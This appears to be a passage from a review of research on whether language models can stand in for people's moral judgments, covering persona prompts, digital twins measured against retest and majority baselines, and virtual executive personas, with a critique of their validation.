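1. The base model writes many first-person life stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself".
2. The researchers estimate the likely age, politics and other traits of each story's narrator and match the stories to real survey participants. If a narrator has an 80% chance of being over 60 and a 50% chance of being conservative, the story's match with a conservative participant over 60 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
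3. The base model answers the survey questions as a continuation of the matched story.

Kang reports that this method matched the spread of human answers in national opinion surveys more closely than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups. With longer stories written as interviews, the models also reproduced differences in moral judgment between American partisans.

Other evidence for the assistant-training explanation is mixed. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions suggests that this training can change moral verdicts. Kirgis found that the larger and more capable models from each company were further from the human average. This is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge, but Kirgis concedes that the study can't identify which stage of training is responsible. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback moved GPT-3 further from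 people, but their own figures don't clearly show this. DaVinci3, the version they believed had this training, was further than DaVinci2 from three of the nine human groups, equally far from one and closer to the other five.

Assistant training is also unlikely to be the whole cause of the exaggerated differences between groups. Simmons found moral mimicry in models including Meta's OPT-30B, which had only pre-training, so a model can learn to associate political labels with moral vocabulary before assistant training. The evidence suggests that assistant training narrows the spread of answers, while the exaggeration comes largely from the text that models learn from and from prompts that define a person by a label.

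That would help to explain why extra detail made personas worse for Smith-Vaniz and colleagues but better for Kang. Researchers gave John Davidson traits that are typical of conservatives, so his description was close to a stereotype before any model used it. The narrators of Kang's stories also have political views, but nobody designed their lives around those views. But Kang's method changes both the model and the persona. Researchers could test which matters more for moral judgment by giving the base and assistant versions of one model the same labels and the same life stories, then comparing the gaps between groups and the spread within them with those of real people.

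## Can a model reproduce one person's moral judgments?

A model can predict how many people in a group will condemn an act without predicting which ones will. Suppose 60 of Dana's 100 colleagues condemn her lie to the manager, and a model that plays each colleague in turn also condemns it 60 times. But if the model assigned those verdicts at random, it would be right about only 52 of the 100 colleagues on average, and its verdict for any one colleague would be almost no guide to what that colleague thinks.

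Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as one particular real person. A twin's accuracy means little until we know how often the person gives the same answer when asked again and how often a guess would be correct.

### Retests and majority answers

You might condemn a lie today and excuse it in two weeks, so even a very good model of your moral judgments won't match every verdict you give. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) notes that people often treat stability as characteristic of moral judgment, although researchers had hardly tested it. The study compares the stability of people's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas with that of their answers to two moral questionnaires.

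Suppose you judge the same cases twice and give the same verdict 80% of the time, while a digital twin matches your verdicts 68% of the time. A researcher could divide 0.68 by 0.80 and report that the twin is 85% as accurate as you are. But if the most common answer among other people matches yours 66% of the time, guessing that answer for each case would score 0.66 / 0.80, or about 83%, without using any information about you.

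A more useful measure is how much of the distance between the majority answer and your own consistency the twin covers:

$$g = \frac{A - M}{R - M}$$

Here $A$ is the twin's agreement with you, $M$ is the majority answer's agreement with you, and $R$ is your agreement with yourself on a retest. In the example, $g$ is 0.02 / 0.14, or 14%.

A twin can score higher than the retest figure. If you have a settled view on every case but slip one time in ten, your answers to the same case on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A twin that always gave your settled view would match 90% of your answers. The choice of cases also matters, because if nearly everyone condemns the acts in a test, a twin can do little better than predicting the majority answer.

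*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates accuracy on single questions from two kinds of correlation. The first compares different people's answers to the same question and is high if harsher people have harsher twins. The second compares one person's answers to different questions and is high if the twin ranks acts in the same order as the person does. A twin based on average opinion would do well on the second, because nearly everyone thinks killing is worse than jumping a queue, but poorly on the first. The study also checks whether a twin's errors depend on the person's own answer, as they would if a model gave everyone the same rating, which would be too mild for harsh judges and too harsh for lenient ones.

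The twins in that study represent 2,058 Americans from a public dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduces the dataset, reports an average retest accuracy of 81.72% across 17 tasks. Most of these tasks test known biases in reasoning rather than moral views. The figure also includes partial credit for numerical answers, so answers of 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 would count as 80% accurate. We therefore can't compare the figure directly with a rate of exact matches.

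### What a model needs to know about someone

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of describing a person to a model. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering their life story and their views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (which covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions), a personality test, economic games and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team's earlier analysis used GPT-4o, but the figures below come from a newer analysis that mostly used Claude Opus 5.5.

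Each prompt described one participant and told the model to imitate them, but left out the answer the model had to predict. Participants matched their own earlier survey answers 79.5% of the time. The last column applies the formula for $g$.

| What the model received | Matches with the person | Divided by retest | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
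| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |

The usual persona prompt, which gives a few demographic facts, is barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Twins given only these facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a twin that had no information about the person 75% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed twin 64% of the time.

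The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. With the same kind of training but only demographic information, it reached just 62.2%, so the detailed information about each person mattered more than the training.

Some of the interview's value came from retrieval. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A model could also work from much less than a two-hour interview, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript.

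The survey mostly measures attitudes. The economic games come closer to moral conduct, because participants decided how much real money to share with others, entrust to them or contribute to a group. In the games, the extra information from interviews and surveys didn't make the twins more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins based on demographics missed the person's choice by 0.27 on average, and twins based on interviews and surveys missed it by 0.29. Guessing the average choice missed by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money.

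Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin might reproduce what you say about loyalty but not what you would do for a friend. But neither the survey nor the games directly tests judgments about particular moral cases.

### Learning from a person's past verdicts

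A twin could also learn from moral choices the person has already made. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests this on 132 people who each decided 40 times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependent children and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Eight models had to predict 20 of a person's choices from the other 20.

The models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seeing the person's past choices helped four of the models and hurt the other four, some only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, going from 58.5% to 64.2%. Those choices did contain useful information, since a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts cases) fitted to each person's 20 choices reached 76.6%, and a small neural network reached 82.4%.

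Another experiment in the same study changes how we should read those figures. The researchers trained four open language models on the pooled first 30 choices of all 132 people and tested them on the last ten. The input described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models could learn only preferences that people share. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree trained on the same choices scored 77.6%.

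A program that doesn't know whose choice it is predicting can therefore do about as well as a decision tree fitted to that individual. Only the small neural network's results suggest that knowing the individual adds much, perhaps five points, though the two experiments divided the data differently. The prompted models didn't capture even what most participants preferred, which is easier than imitating one person. The study gives no figure for how consistently these people repeat their own choices, so we don't know how much better a twin could do.

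*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate moral model for each person. The researchers recruited 200 people online, who each answered 300 yes-or-no questions, nearly all of them everyday moral dilemmas. They first fine-tuned BERT, a small model from 2018, on answers from 120 people. They then made a copy for each participant and trained it further on about 200 of that person's answers, mixed with some from the group.

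The individual models predicted 63.4% of a person's answers, and the group model predicted 60.2%. Using two hundred verdicts from one person therefore raised accuracy by about three percentage points. There is again no retest figure, but if these people would repeat 80% of their answers, the individual models closed about a sixth of the gap between the group model and the people's own consistency. BERT is also far weaker than current models, and everyday dilemmas vary much more than pairs of patients who differ on three features.

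A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the individual models had learned something specific to each person. Deng and colleagues picked dilemmas on which two participants' models gave opposite answers, then asked both participants about them. The participants disagreed on 43% of these dilemmas, and when they did, each gave the answer their own model predicted 77% of the time. For dilemmas picked by a model without individual training, the figures were 37% and 48%. Even so, the individual models predicted both people's answers correctly on only a third of the dilemmas they picked, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Deng and colleagues warn that someone could use such models to choose questions that divide people.

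### Virtual chief executives

Chief executives seldom take part in psychology experiments, but they leave a long public record. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, tried to turn that record into personas that could answer moral questions.

They began with 25 heads of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies and collected video interviews, news articles and annual reports. A text-analysis program scored each document from 0 to 10 on the five original moral foundations, and the researchers summarised each executive's scores. They then built four versions of every executive with an OpenAI model:

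- one with only demographic and career details
- one that could search the collected texts
- one with the foundation scores
- one with both the scores and the texts

Each version filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The table shows how strongly each version's results correlated with the scores from the texts across the 25 executives.

| Foundation | Demographics | Texts | Scores | Scores and texts |
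|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Purity | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The version with only the scores did best, so the researchers used it to create personas of 181 executives. The personas judged six dilemmas, including the footbridge and switch cases, on a scale from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 6 (absolutely acceptable). In one prompt, the researchers told a persona to rely on a single foundation score at a time, and in another they told it to use all five together. They ran each prompt five times.

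The comparison was a 2015 study by Crone and Laham, in which 307 people filled in the questionnaire and judged whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save several. People who cared more about harm or purity found the sacrifice less acceptable, while those who cared more about loyalty found it more acceptable. Purity explained about as much as harm did, which counted against the prediction from Gray's theory that concern about harm would clearly matter most.

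The next table shows standardised coefficients. A coefficient of −0.25 means that when a person's score on a foundation is one standard deviation higher and their other scores stay the same, their acceptability rating is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The persona figures are averages over five runs.

| Foundation | People | Personas, one score at a time | Personas, all scores together |
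|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Fairness | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Authority | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Purity | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.01 |

Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning but with too little aversion to harm. They think this weaker aversion may be realistic for executives, who often reason in a calculating, outcome-focused way. They present the personas as a complement to human participants, not a replacement.

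### Why the match is doubtful

The first comparison was close to circular. The successful version received foundation scores, and the researchers judged it by whether its questionnaire answers reproduced those scores. Its success shows that a model can turn "purity: 7" into suitable answers about purity. A persona that had captured an executive's real views from the texts would have failed if the text-analysis program had misread those views. That may explain why texts seemed to add noise here while long interviews helped in the study by Park and colleagues, who compared their twins' answers with the person's own. An annual report also probably contains less about someone's moral outlook than a two-hour interview about their life.

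The scores themselves may contain little information about the executives. The executives' median loyalty scores all lay between 6.16 and 6.87, while one executive's documents scored anywhere from 2.25 to 8.21. Much of the difference between two executives' scores could therefore come from which documents the researchers happened to find. The version with the scores also did worse than the demographic version in one respect, because its average questionnaire results were further from the text scores on all five foundations.

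In the dilemma experiment, the personas' scores had almost no stable relationship with their verdicts. When personas used one score at a time, the coefficient for care was 0.17 in the first run and −0.07 in the second, and only the coefficient for authority kept the same sign in all five runs. When personas used all five scores together, only the coefficient for loyalty did. The five scores together explained between 0.3% and 1.5% of the variation in verdicts, less than the average of about 2.8% that five random predictors would explain with 181 personas.

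The researchers' main evidence of a match is that most of the personas' correlations didn't differ significantly from the human ones. But the human correlations were weak, ranging from −0.21 for care to 0.04 for loyalty. If the personas' verdicts had been unrelated to their scores, with all five correlations exactly zero, the same test with samples of this size would have found a significant difference for care and none for the other four foundations. The researchers got this same result with both prompts, so the test can't distinguish a partial match from no relationship.

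A coefficient near zero for care means that personas with high care scores were no more reluctant to sacrifice someone than personas with low ones. On average, the personas still found sacrifice slightly unacceptable, rating it 2.99, where 3 means "slightly unacceptable".

The prompt may have influenced that average, because it included a worked example with six ratings averaging 3.17. The personas' averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so there was little variation for the foundations to explain. Two of the dilemmas also differ from the usual kind. In one, a firefighter chooses between rescuing a child and rescuing five adults. In the other, a border guard can let refugees in at the risk of a violent attack on the guard's own country. Someone who cares a great deal about suffering might find it more acceptable to let the refugees in, which would weaken any link between care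 and low ratings.

Above all, no executive answered any of the questions. Crone and Laham's participants weren't a sample of executives, so the researchers could treat similarity to them as success and difference from them as realism. Even a perfect match with the 307 people would have concerned patterns across a group. It wouldn't show that any one persona judges as the executive it represents does. In the punishment game, Liu and colleagues matched each persona to a human player, so they at least had the right kind of human data to test whether a model reproduces an individual's judgments.

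### When a stand-in is defensible

Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, groups the usual standards for simulated participants into correspondence (whether they behave as people do) and consistency (whether they stay in character). Some researchers accept a simulation that meets these standards even if nobody knows how it works. Others object that a flawed process can produce correct results, which matters more to a psychologist studying how people judge than to someone who only wants a prediction. Flórez Sánchez recommends using such simulations as exploratory tools, alongside other methods.

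A stand-in is easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm and people will check the results. A researcher with 200 draft dilemmas and one hour of an executive's time could use personas to pick the 20 most promising. An assistant could draft a reply in your name if you read it before it goes out. A published claim about how a named executive would treat a whistleblower is much harder to defend, because the executive may never have expressed a view and readers can't check the claim. Park and colleagues, several of whom have a stake in a company that sells such simulations, say any use that depends on the exact size of an effect, differences between subgroups or the spread of opinion needs validation against people.

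For moral judgments, that validation should use people of the kind the twins represent and dilemmas on which those people disagree. Each person would judge every dilemma twice, some weeks apart, and researchers would withhold those verdicts from the twin. They could then report how often the twin agrees with the person, next to the retest and majority figures, and check whether harsher people have harsher twins. They should also change the facts of some cases to see whether the person's and the twin's verdicts change together. They would need to repeat the validation for each new model, because a twin's answers can change when the model behind it does. Twenty executives who each judged 30 dilemmas would supply 600 pairs of verdicts, whereas the study of virtual chief executives had none.
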